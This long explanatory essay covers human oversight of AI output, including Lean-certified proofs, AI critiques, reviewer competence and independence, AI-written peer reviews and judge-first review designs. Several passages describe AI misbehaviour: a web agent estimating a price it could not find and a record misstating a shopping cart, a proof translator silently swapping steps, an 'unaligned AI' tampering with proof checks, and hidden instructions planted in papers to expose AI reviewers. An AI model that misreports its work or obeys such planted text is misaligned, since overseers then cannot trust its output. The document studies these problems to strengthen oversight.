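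The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic's model proved the computation takes at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is a constant. No fixed power n^k is enough for large n, because n^k equals exp(k log n) and c(log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for any k.

The VP ≠ VNP paper is 70 pages long and comes with roughly 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reported the day after the paper's release that no human mathematician had checked it. Aaronson still considers the proofs certified to a level "considerably *beyond*" what journals normally demand. Lean's kernel doesn't tire or accept a step because it looks familiar, as referees can. It can also check proofs that nobody could read. *The stochastic parrots have apparently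 proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the AI-written proof of that hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second for 40 hours a week would take more than two years.

People still have to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it to check that it means what they think it means, but this is usually far less work than reading the proof. VP ≠ VNP shows why this check matters. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Aaronson therefore describes the lower bounds as covering all the other number systems. But Anthropic's paper is titled "VP ≠ VNP over every field", and "field" is the mathematical term for a number system of this sort. Both descriptions can be right, because the permanent is not the only polynomial in VNP, but someone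 has to read the formal statement to know exactly what the certificate covers.

The hospital could make a more serious mistake by relying on a proof that uses the wrong definition. Suppose the AI proves in Lean that its scheduler never makes overlapping bookings, but the formal definition counts two bookings as overlapping only if they start at the same minute. The theorem is true, but the scheduler can still put one patient into theatre 3 at 9:00 and another at 9:10. A reviewer can catch this by asking the AI to prove that those two bookings overlap and seeing that it cannot. Even with the right definition, the theorem is about the program as written in Lean. Ammkrn notes that anyone who extends it to the compiled program, which the hospital will run, must also trust the compiler.

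A hostile author could also tamper with how Lean interprets the statement, or attack the computer that runs the check. The Lean reference manual lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases that call for extra precautions. In these cases, a person writes the theorem statement in a trusted setting. A tool called comparator then builds the AI's proof in isolation, rechecks it with the kernel, and confirms that the proved statement matches the one the person wrote.

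Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the accompanying written proof may contain errors. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down, and concludes that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a step without flagging the change. The theorem is still proved, provided its formal statement is right. But a mathematician who borrows a step from the written paper cannot assume that Lean has checked it.

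Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a problem harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts. This rules out a general-purpose machine check on translations, but a person can still compare one theorem with one page of definitions.

### Certificates and understanding

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture has a machine-checked proof that people have also understood. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) describes how it obtained the proof. Its system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Four researchers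 at Stanford, who had proved a special case in August, then read the proof and sent comments.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons for believing the result: the Lean certificate, and the fact that experts have gone over the proof and understood it. Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, had not yet understood the proof. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson records that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein withdrew an earlier proof after a colleague found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma. Lean would not have accepted that proof until they fixed the flaw.

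The experts' reading adds little to the certificate for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but it adds more for everyone who wants to use the ideas. The Stanford group, with a colleague at MIT, has already written an exposition from which others can learn the argument. Experts are also needed to explain what a theorem means. After the announcement, one computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out one kind of quantum speedup, which few people expected to exist, and has no effect on the quantum algorithm for factoring numbers. No Lean certificate could have settled that disagreement, because it was about the theorem's significance. If an AI-written report cites a certified theorem in support of a practical conclusion, an expert still needs to judge whether the theorem supports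 it.

Many certified proofs have not had such readers. OpenAI released 372 results on one day in October 2026, some of them with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, found its proof impossible to read without AI help. The main claims about the central construction were scattered across the paper, and Moshkovitz had to ask an OpenAI model to piece them together. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen presumes that OpenAI's proof of another long-open problem is correct, but expects to need time to digest it and calls the accompanying account of the reasoning "interesting but opaque".

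In a September 2026 statement, winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. That concern applies less to work that people want only for its result. The hospital does not need to know why its scheduler never double-books a theatre until it wants to change the scheduler. An engineer who understands the proof could then tell which changes are safe.

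### AI critiques and debate

Most of the claims in the hospital's report have no formal version, but a second AI system can criticise the first one's work. This can help because confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. A reviewer who would never notice that the report counts 40 cancelled operations twice can confirm it in a minute when told which rows to compare. The results so far are mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* notes that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find bugs in AI-written code, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

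A critique is also AI output, and a mistaken one does harm if the reviewer adopts it without checking. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, measured this effect with an AI assistant that searches the web to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Ten groups of about 72 people judged whether sentences were accurate. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's work. The main comparison used 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence in its verdict was low.

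People without help were right on 71% of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly and 62% of those it had got wrong. With the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict, people reached 86% on the first kind but did significantly worse than the unaided group on the second, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The only version that reliably raised overall accuracy showed search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, without any reasoning or verdict, so people had to judge the evidence for themselves. They scored 79% on the first kind and 64% on the second. A reviewer who commissions a critique should therefore ask for the rows, page or quotation that would expose the fault, and treat the critic's overall opinion as much less useful.

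Debate is meant to counter misleading advice by having an opponent challenge each argument. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the points in dispute. In the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, reading debates raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points. The DeepMind study tried a simpler version, in which people saw one case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate" and neither side answered the other. People did about as well as they did without assistance, whether the assistant was right or wrong, and the researchers suspect that people may have ignored both cases.

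The lack of any reply may be part of the reason. *Human-AI Complementarity* also concludes from earlier experiments that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not, such as the contents of a text the judge has not read, but in the fact-checking task people could search the web themselves. Debate is also unreliable when the two sides disagree about something the judge cannot verify, because a persuasive but wrong argument may win.

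Offering alternatives is not enough either. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, showed people up to three possible answers from an AI system in random order, each with a short rationale. On a test of spotting AI deception, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time when the system's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right.

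### Dividing judgments between people and AI

Another approach is to let the AI decide the cases it handles well and send people the rest. This can beat both the people and the AI when they make different mistakes, a condition that researchers call human-AI complementarity. The improvement over accepting every AI answer is easy to calculate:

gain = s × (h − m)

Here s is the share of cases that go to people, h is their accuracy on those cases, and m is the AI's accuracy on the same cases. It does not matter if people are less accurate than the AI overall, as long as the organisation can find cases on which they are more accurate.

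The DeepMind researchers ran their assistant 50 times on each sentence, taking its most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The assistant was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the assistant 60.5%. Sending those sentences, 14.6% of the total, to people raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations.

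Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because the round with quotations was open to people who had taken part before, and the researchers compared it with ratings from the first round. In a later round, practised people without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. An organisation that builds such a system should expect to test it again as its reviewers improve.

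Shi and colleagues tried the approach on harder and more varied material, with 3,957 items from eight datasets and 416 people. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans, deception and factual errors. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings, the best actual rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

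The approach fails when confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That leaves many wrong answers given with high confidence, which never reach a person, and many right answers given with low confidence, which a person may overturn. The DeepMind system had an easier job, with a single type of task and 50 runs per sentence, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

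AI assistance appeared to weaken the approach by reducing the differences between human and AI judgments that it depends on. Without help, the committees were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. When they chose from Sonnet's suggested answers, that fell to 20.6%, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. The results were similar for a second method, in which Gemini split each task into parts and people were supposed to supply the parts it was unsure of. On one dataset, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign people to these conditions, so they do not claim to have proven that the assistance caused these results. Still, an organisation that wants people to correct an AI's mistakes has good reason to collect their judgments before they see its answers.

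### Reading the record of an agent's steps

After an AI agent carries out a task, reviewers often have to rely on the record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in these records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its plan, actions and regular screenshots.

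In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could step in while it worked. The hardest task was to compare the cost of annual and daily aquarium tickets for a family, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, the record listed three items added to a shopping cart when the cart held only two, and the participant believed the record. The full record contained too much repetitive detail for people to follow comfortably, and several checked only the final answer unless it looked odd.

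The second study tested three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked each statement to a screenshot, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification, which also took the longest to use. Each design came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. Participants' explanations for their mistakes are more informative. They often approved a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a reasonable process is weak evidence of a right answer, because an agent can search the right website and still copy the wrong price.

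In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary record with a display that combined the specification with the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged two right and two wrong answers with each display. The counts below follow from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary record | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
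| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers approved | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when approving a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |

The display did not help participants catch more wrong answers. Accuracy was higher with it only because participants wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a study. Participants who found an error did so faster with the display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but those who missed one were considerably more confident in their approval. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements raised this confidence. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported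 as complete also got a tick. A ready-made checklist carries the same risk in any review if the system under review fills it in.

Participants valued the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors in the second study. But every display, old or new, showed only what the agent had done. One participant worried about whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough and said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." The hospital's report raises a similar problem because it may have left out a seventh study. Links to the six studies it cites would not reveal the omission, so the reviewer has to run a separate search.

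## Choosing reviewers and keeping them competent and independent

A reviewer who knows the research on scheduling software might notice at once that the hospital's report leaves out the seventh study. Someone new to the subject would first have to suspect an omission and then search for it. So before the hospital relies on reviewers, it should find out what they can do without the AI. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, suggests asking whether the person "could still do the job without the AI".

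That is a sensible test for a radiologist or a contract lawyer, but it is too strict for some work. A theatre manager can tell whether the scheduler's proof defines overlapping bookings correctly, even if nobody at the hospital could write the proof in Lean. The knowledge a reviewer needs also depends on the role. Laux points out that a doctor working with a medical AI system must know medicine, while an auditor looking for bias in its recommendations may need advanced statistics more than a medical degree. An organisation should list the judgments it wants from each reviewer and test the reviewer's ability to make them. Seniority is a poor substitute for this test, since experts also rely on AI too much when they work slightly outside their field, as P15 did with Go.

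### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin and colleagues use the term Cognitive Integrity Threshold for the minimum understanding a person needs to oversee AI. They define it separately for each field, role and way of using AI, and divide it into three capacities. Verification is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions behind fluent language. Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure when the system fails. Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and to stop or call for help. Strength in one capacity cannot make up for weakness in another, so a reviewer who finds every arithmetical slip but never halts a task that lacks data is below the threshold.

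Reviewers need less skill than they would to do the work by hand. In Lin and colleagues' example, a software developer need not memorise a language's syntax but must understand what the program relies on and how it could fail. The Go case shows that this line is hard to draw, because a reviewer who doesn't know the language can't spot a discarded error.

Lin and colleagues suggest ways to test the three capacities without AI help. Developers could diagnose a bug an examiner has put into a program. Doctors could review patient charts containing errors, or work out the possible diagnoses without a summary. An organisation can score such tests, but the position paper gives no data or pass mark, so nobody yet knows what score is high enough.

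To find a pass mark, researchers would have to show that people who score below it catch fewer errors in AI output. They could give reviewers the unaided test and a set of AI outputs with known faults, then compare the two scores. Lin and colleagues claim that oversight often collapses at a threshold. If so, the detection rate should drop sharply below some test score. If it declines gradually instead, there is no natural threshold, and each organisation has to choose a pass mark by weighing the harm from missed errors against the expense of better reviewers. A hospital with eight reviewers could not tell a sharp drop from a gradual one, so several organisations would need to pool their results.

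A pass mark based on accuracy would also have to rise as AI systems improve, because reviewers must correct a larger share of a better system's errors to break even. A reviewer whose skills haven't changed could pass with this year's system and fail with next year's. Until someone does this research, the three capacities are more useful as a guide to what to test than as a pass-or-fail standard.

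### How reviewers lose skill, and how to keep it up

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. AI agents make this worse because they act faster than people can follow and repeatedly ask for approval. People who keep approving stop paying close attention and lose the practice that keeps their judgment sharp.

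One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These arguments explain why adapting would be difficult, but only long-term studies could show that people fail to adapt.

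The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an observational study of experienced doctors at several centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those they did without the AI afterwards. This fall would be alarming if lost skill caused it, but the patients before and after also differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of the looking. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, though it probably would have if the doctors had become worse at finding them.

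Randomised experiments avoid the problem of comparing different patients, but they cover short periods. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes experiments in mathematics and reading in which people working alone right after brief AI help gave up sooner and did worse. It also describes an experiment in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library than those without it. The paper cautions that these results don't establish lasting skill loss, and it cites a study that detected no later decline. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant and then without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once the assistant was removed, but this may be because weaker solvers asked more often.

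The evidence that AI help can keep people from learning a skill is thus stronger than the evidence that it takes away a skill they already have. This matters most for future reviewers. If a hospital lets software read all the easy scans, its current radiologists may stay competent for years, but new ones will not have those scans to learn from.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans a week, taking four minutes each with the software and eight without it. Reading ten of them unaided adds 40 minutes a week. The hospital can run the software on those ten afterwards, so patients still benefit from it. The unaided readings also give the hospital a record of what the radiologist finds alone, which would reveal a decline in skill early. A less demanding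 measure is to show people how they have been using AI and what that means for their own practice. In the experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), this feedback led people to leave less of the thinking to an AI assistant.

### Arranging review on the assumption that reviewers may fail

A competent reviewer can still have reasons to approve bad work. Laux proposes six principles of "institutionalised distrust", which treat overseers as warily as democracies treat officials. An institution must justify its use of AI and its choice of overseers, preferably with evidence that they can do the job. Auditors serve limited terms, groups make important decisions, and no single oversight body holds all the power. People harmed by a decision can appeal or sue, and the public can see how the oversight works.

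Laux expects these principles to improve overseers' incentives but is less sure they will improve competence. Limited terms stop an auditor from growing too close to a client, but the auditor may have to leave just after learning how the system works. Groups can correct their members' mistakes or amplify them. Laux therefore suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

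A hospital or company can apply the same distrust through more specific measures:

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate duties | The reviewer benefits if the output passes | The reviewer knows the project less well and needs briefing |
| A second reviewer who does not see the first verdict | One person's lapse, bias or dishonesty | Up to twice the reviewing time, plus time to settle disagreements |
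| Rotation | Boredom, or loyalty to the people under review | Lost knowledge of the system |
| Disclosure of interests | A hidden reason to favour or oppose the output | Fewer eligible reviewers, especially in small fields |
| Pay not tied to throughput | Hurried approval | Fewer reviews per hour |
| Outside audit | An organisation that would rather not find its own faults | Fees, and access to confidential material |
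| Protection for people who object | Reviewers who see a fault but stay silent | Delay when an objection is mistaken |

Duties are particularly hard to separate with AI agents, because the person who uses an agent for a task usually also approves its actions, and each refusal delays the task. At the hospital, the manager who chose the scheduler can supply facts for the review but should not approve the report that recommends buying it.

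The second reviewer can check only the claims that depend on an expert's judgment. The hospital's report has 12 of these, and checking them would take about five hours. Both reviewers should write down their verdicts before they compare notes, so that neither copies the other. They could still make the same mistake if both learned the same wrong rule. The hospital can reduce that risk by choosing people with different training. For example, an anaesthetist and a theatre nurse could separately judge whether staff can safely prepare a theatre in 25 minutes.

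*Flow-by-Flow* cites a finding that when promotions reduce the hours patent examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Inexperience probably doesn't explain this, since the promoted examiners had, if anything, more experience than before. An organisation can pay for more review time and judge diligence by how well reviewers do on cases with known answers. Rewarding reviewers for rejections would not solve the problem, because it would give them a reason to reject good work.

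Changing the pay will not help much if the workload stays impossible. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for and where the AI was weak, and to discuss cases with colleagues. These are the views of a few small groups, but they suggest that people put more effort into oversight when they can see that it makes a difference.

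Disclosing an interest helps only if someone then reassigns the work. Outside auditors have interests too, and Laux warns that those who depend on repeat business from a large AI company may go easy on it. Limiting auditors' terms helps, and having a regulator choose them would help too.

Reviewers who object take a personal risk, because the delay they cause is easier to see than the harm they prevent. An organisation can let them record their dissent and take it to someone outside the project, and can choose not to penalise honest objections that turn out to be wrong. It should also accept "I can't judge this" as a verdict. Lin and colleagues recommend giving reviewers credit for time spent raising concerns.

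### Reviewers who delegate to AI

All these measures assume that reviewers do the reviewing themselves. Peer review at AI conferences shows how often this may not be true. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classified 15,899 of the public reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half of all the reviews.

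Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector, but false positives can explain very little of the result. The detector labeled none of the human-written reviews from ICLR 2022 as fully AI-generated. NeurIPS (2026), another AI conference, cites audits that put the detector's false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag at most about 76 of ICLR's 75,800 reviews.

The 21% is a better estimate of how many reviews AI wrote than of how many reviewers let AI decide, because some reviewers may have read the paper, formed a view and asked an AI system to write it up. Emi notes that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and argues that scores would not differ if AI had only reworded people's opinions. The difference is some evidence that reviewers delegated their judgment, but it could also arise if lenient or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI.

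ICLR lets reviewers use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output. In 2026, ICML, another large machine learning conference, assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned AI entirely. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers enforced the ban. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file for any AI system reading it to include two phrases in the review, picked at random from a list of 170,000. They caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers that those people had submitted.

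The trick mainly catches people who give the whole file to an AI system and copy the result. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of ICML reviewers. Among respondents whose policy banned AI, 22.5% admitted using it anyway, and among those whose policy allowed limited use, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use. Some of the papers and reviewers were randomly assigned to the two policies, and the choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or final decisions. This does not show that delegating to AI is harmless, because many reviewers broke the policy they were under.

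A conference asks several people to review a paper so that each may notice something the others miss. If they all delegate to similar AI systems, they may all miss the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve. Using a different type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of one such type were correlated with those of language models.

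The problem is worse when the work under review is AI output. If a hospital reviewer pastes the scheduling report into a model similar to the one that wrote it, both models may overlook the same faulty assumption. The hospital has paid for a human check but received an AI check it could have run cheaply itself. It also believes a person has read the report, so it may skip other precautions.

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured the loss of variety in ICLR reviews. Gusev used AI models to list the problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. Overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list, so if two reviews raise five and eight problems and share one, their overlap is 20%. Average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Over the same period, the number of problems that a third review added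 to those raised by the other two fell from 6.12 to 5.46 on average.

Across 2026 and 2027, two reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more when a detector flagged both as AI-written than when it flagged neither. Similar wording explains only part of this, because overlap rose by less than one point when an AI model rewrote older human reviews without changing their content. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and Gusev does not claim that AI use caused the increase. Overlap is not always bad, since two careful readers should both notice a serious flaw. The study did not measure whether the problems raised in the reviews were real.

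Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a similar pattern in scores. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores were also better at predicting which papers ICLR accepted, but this is weak evidence of better judgment because the people deciding read the reviews first.

AI can still contribute to review if the organisation uses it openly. Baumann and colleagues describe how AAAI, another AI conference, provided a labelled AI review alongside the human ones in 2026. Surveyed participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but also thought them more likely to contain errors and to dwell on minor issues. A hospital could similarly run its own AI critique, ask its reviewers to write their findings before they see it, and compare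 the two to find out what the reviewers add.

Since a ban is hard to enforce, the hospital could also pick a few reviews at random and ask the reviewers to explain their main findings in a ten-minute conversation without notes. Someone who had only copied an AI critique would probably struggle, though doing well would not prove that a reviewer had worked alone.

### Whether more layers spread responsibility too thinly

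Adding reviewers can weaken a review. Each may check less carefully, expecting someone else to catch the error, and after a failure each can blame the others. This is a serious risk when everyone answers the same broad question. If three managers sign the same 30-page report, for example, no one can tell afterwards what any of them checked.

An organisation can reduce the risk by giving each person a separate question and recording each answer under that person's name. At the hospital, the analyst would be responsible for rerunning the simulation, the theatre nurse for the 25-minute claim, and the medical director for the decision to buy. When two people judge the same claim separately, the hospital can score each of them, so neither can shift blame to the other. This follows Lin and colleagues' principle that people should bear responsibility only in proportion to their ability to verify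 the work and intervene.

Extra reviewers must also contribute something new. In Gusev's figures, about 85% of the problems in a third ICLR review were new in 2026, and about 75% in 2027. If that share keeps falling, conferences may do better to give two reviewers more time than to recruit a third. Adding reviewers will not help if none of them can judge the claim. Lin and colleagues say that the organisation must then redesign how people work with the system, limit what the system may do on its own, or give the responsibility to people who can fulfil it.

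## Deciding what the reviewer is shown and in what order

The theatre nurse at the hospital has to judge whether staff can safely prepare a theatre for the next patient in 25 minutes, as the AI estimates. A nurse who would have guessed 40 minutes might settle on 30 after reading that figure. Psychologists call this anchoring, where the first number or answer people see pulls their later decisions towards it. The hospital could prevent it by asking the nurse for a written estimate before handing over the AI's report.

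That request is an example of cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Examples from those fields include checklists and a rule that doctors must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In AI review, cognitive forcing usually means that reviewers record a judgment before they see the AI's answer. This takes longer than showing the answer from the start, and people tend to dislike it. The same paper notes that the methods that reduced overreliance on AI the most were often the ones people found most frustrating.

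### Why judging first was expected to help

The theoretical paper *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* explains how it might help reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first tend to build their thinking around it and may never come up with an alternative. If they have already thought of one, they can ask which answer fits the evidence better.

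Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's result also makes them look at the evidence. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists looked less at cancers that the AI had missed. Their median cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear.

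However, reviewers who judge before seeing the AI's answer may anchor on their own and reject good advice as well as bad. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and, on average, did not perform better with them.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested both possibilities on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each classroom scenario, they chose a teaching plan and the reason for it, and an answer counted as correct only if both were right. Each participant with AI advice received six recommendations that matched an expert panel's answer and six with a plausible error. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the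 misleading advice described the silence as a lack of engagement.

When the AI's advice was misleading, people who made their own judgment before seeing it were right 53.5% of the time, while those who saw the advice first were right 37.3% of the time. The first group did about as well as a third group that had no AI. When the advice was sound, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference well within chance.

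Half of the AI recommendations in Yan's experiment were wrong, a far higher error rate than most organisations would accept. If an AI system is right with probability a, these figures imply that judging first changes accuracy by 16.2(1 − a) − 1.0a percentage points. The gain is 7.6 points at 50% accuracy and 0.7 at 90%, and it disappears at about 94%. The one-point loss when the AI is right is also very uncertain. Yan's confidence interval includes a loss of roughly 12 points, in which case the gain would disappear at 57% accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that judging first helps when the advice is bad, but weak evidence that it improves accuracy with a reliable system.

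A medical trial gives a better idea of how much accuracy reviewers may lose by answering before they see the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had 70 physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The researchers did not add errors to its advice. Physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the analysis from the start scored 85%. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but the group that saw the analysis first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone averaged 87%, so neither order did better than simply accepting the AI's answers.

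The trial also exposed a flaw in its judge-first procedure. Physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of judge-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should run the AI before giving it the reviewer's answer.

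Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), 130 people solved brain teasers, and those who decided before getting AI help did better than those who had it throughout or not at all. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

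### When a reliable system starts to fail

Most of these experiments used an AI whose quality stayed the same. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice a system getting worse, and whether making their own judgment before seeing its advice would help. The 48 participants, recruited in Germany, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system that had been 96% accurate in validation tests.

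The researchers had in fact edited the recommendations. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before each recording. The other half classified the recording and rated their confidence first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their classification.

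Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants would have done better to accept every AI answer in the first block and to ignore the AI in the other three, because in those three their final answers were less accurate than the judge-first group's unaided answers. The unaided answers did not get significantly worse over the experiment.

The researchers had expected the judge-first group to resist bad advice better. But in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, that group scored 52%, while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The divergence between the groups across the four blocks was statistically significant. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, though, the final gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is poor evidence that judging first does harm. The result does show that judging first gave no dependable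 protection. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with the AI in the last block was right, and people in the judge-first group had often recorded the right answer before giving it up.

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the decline unprompted, three in each group. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

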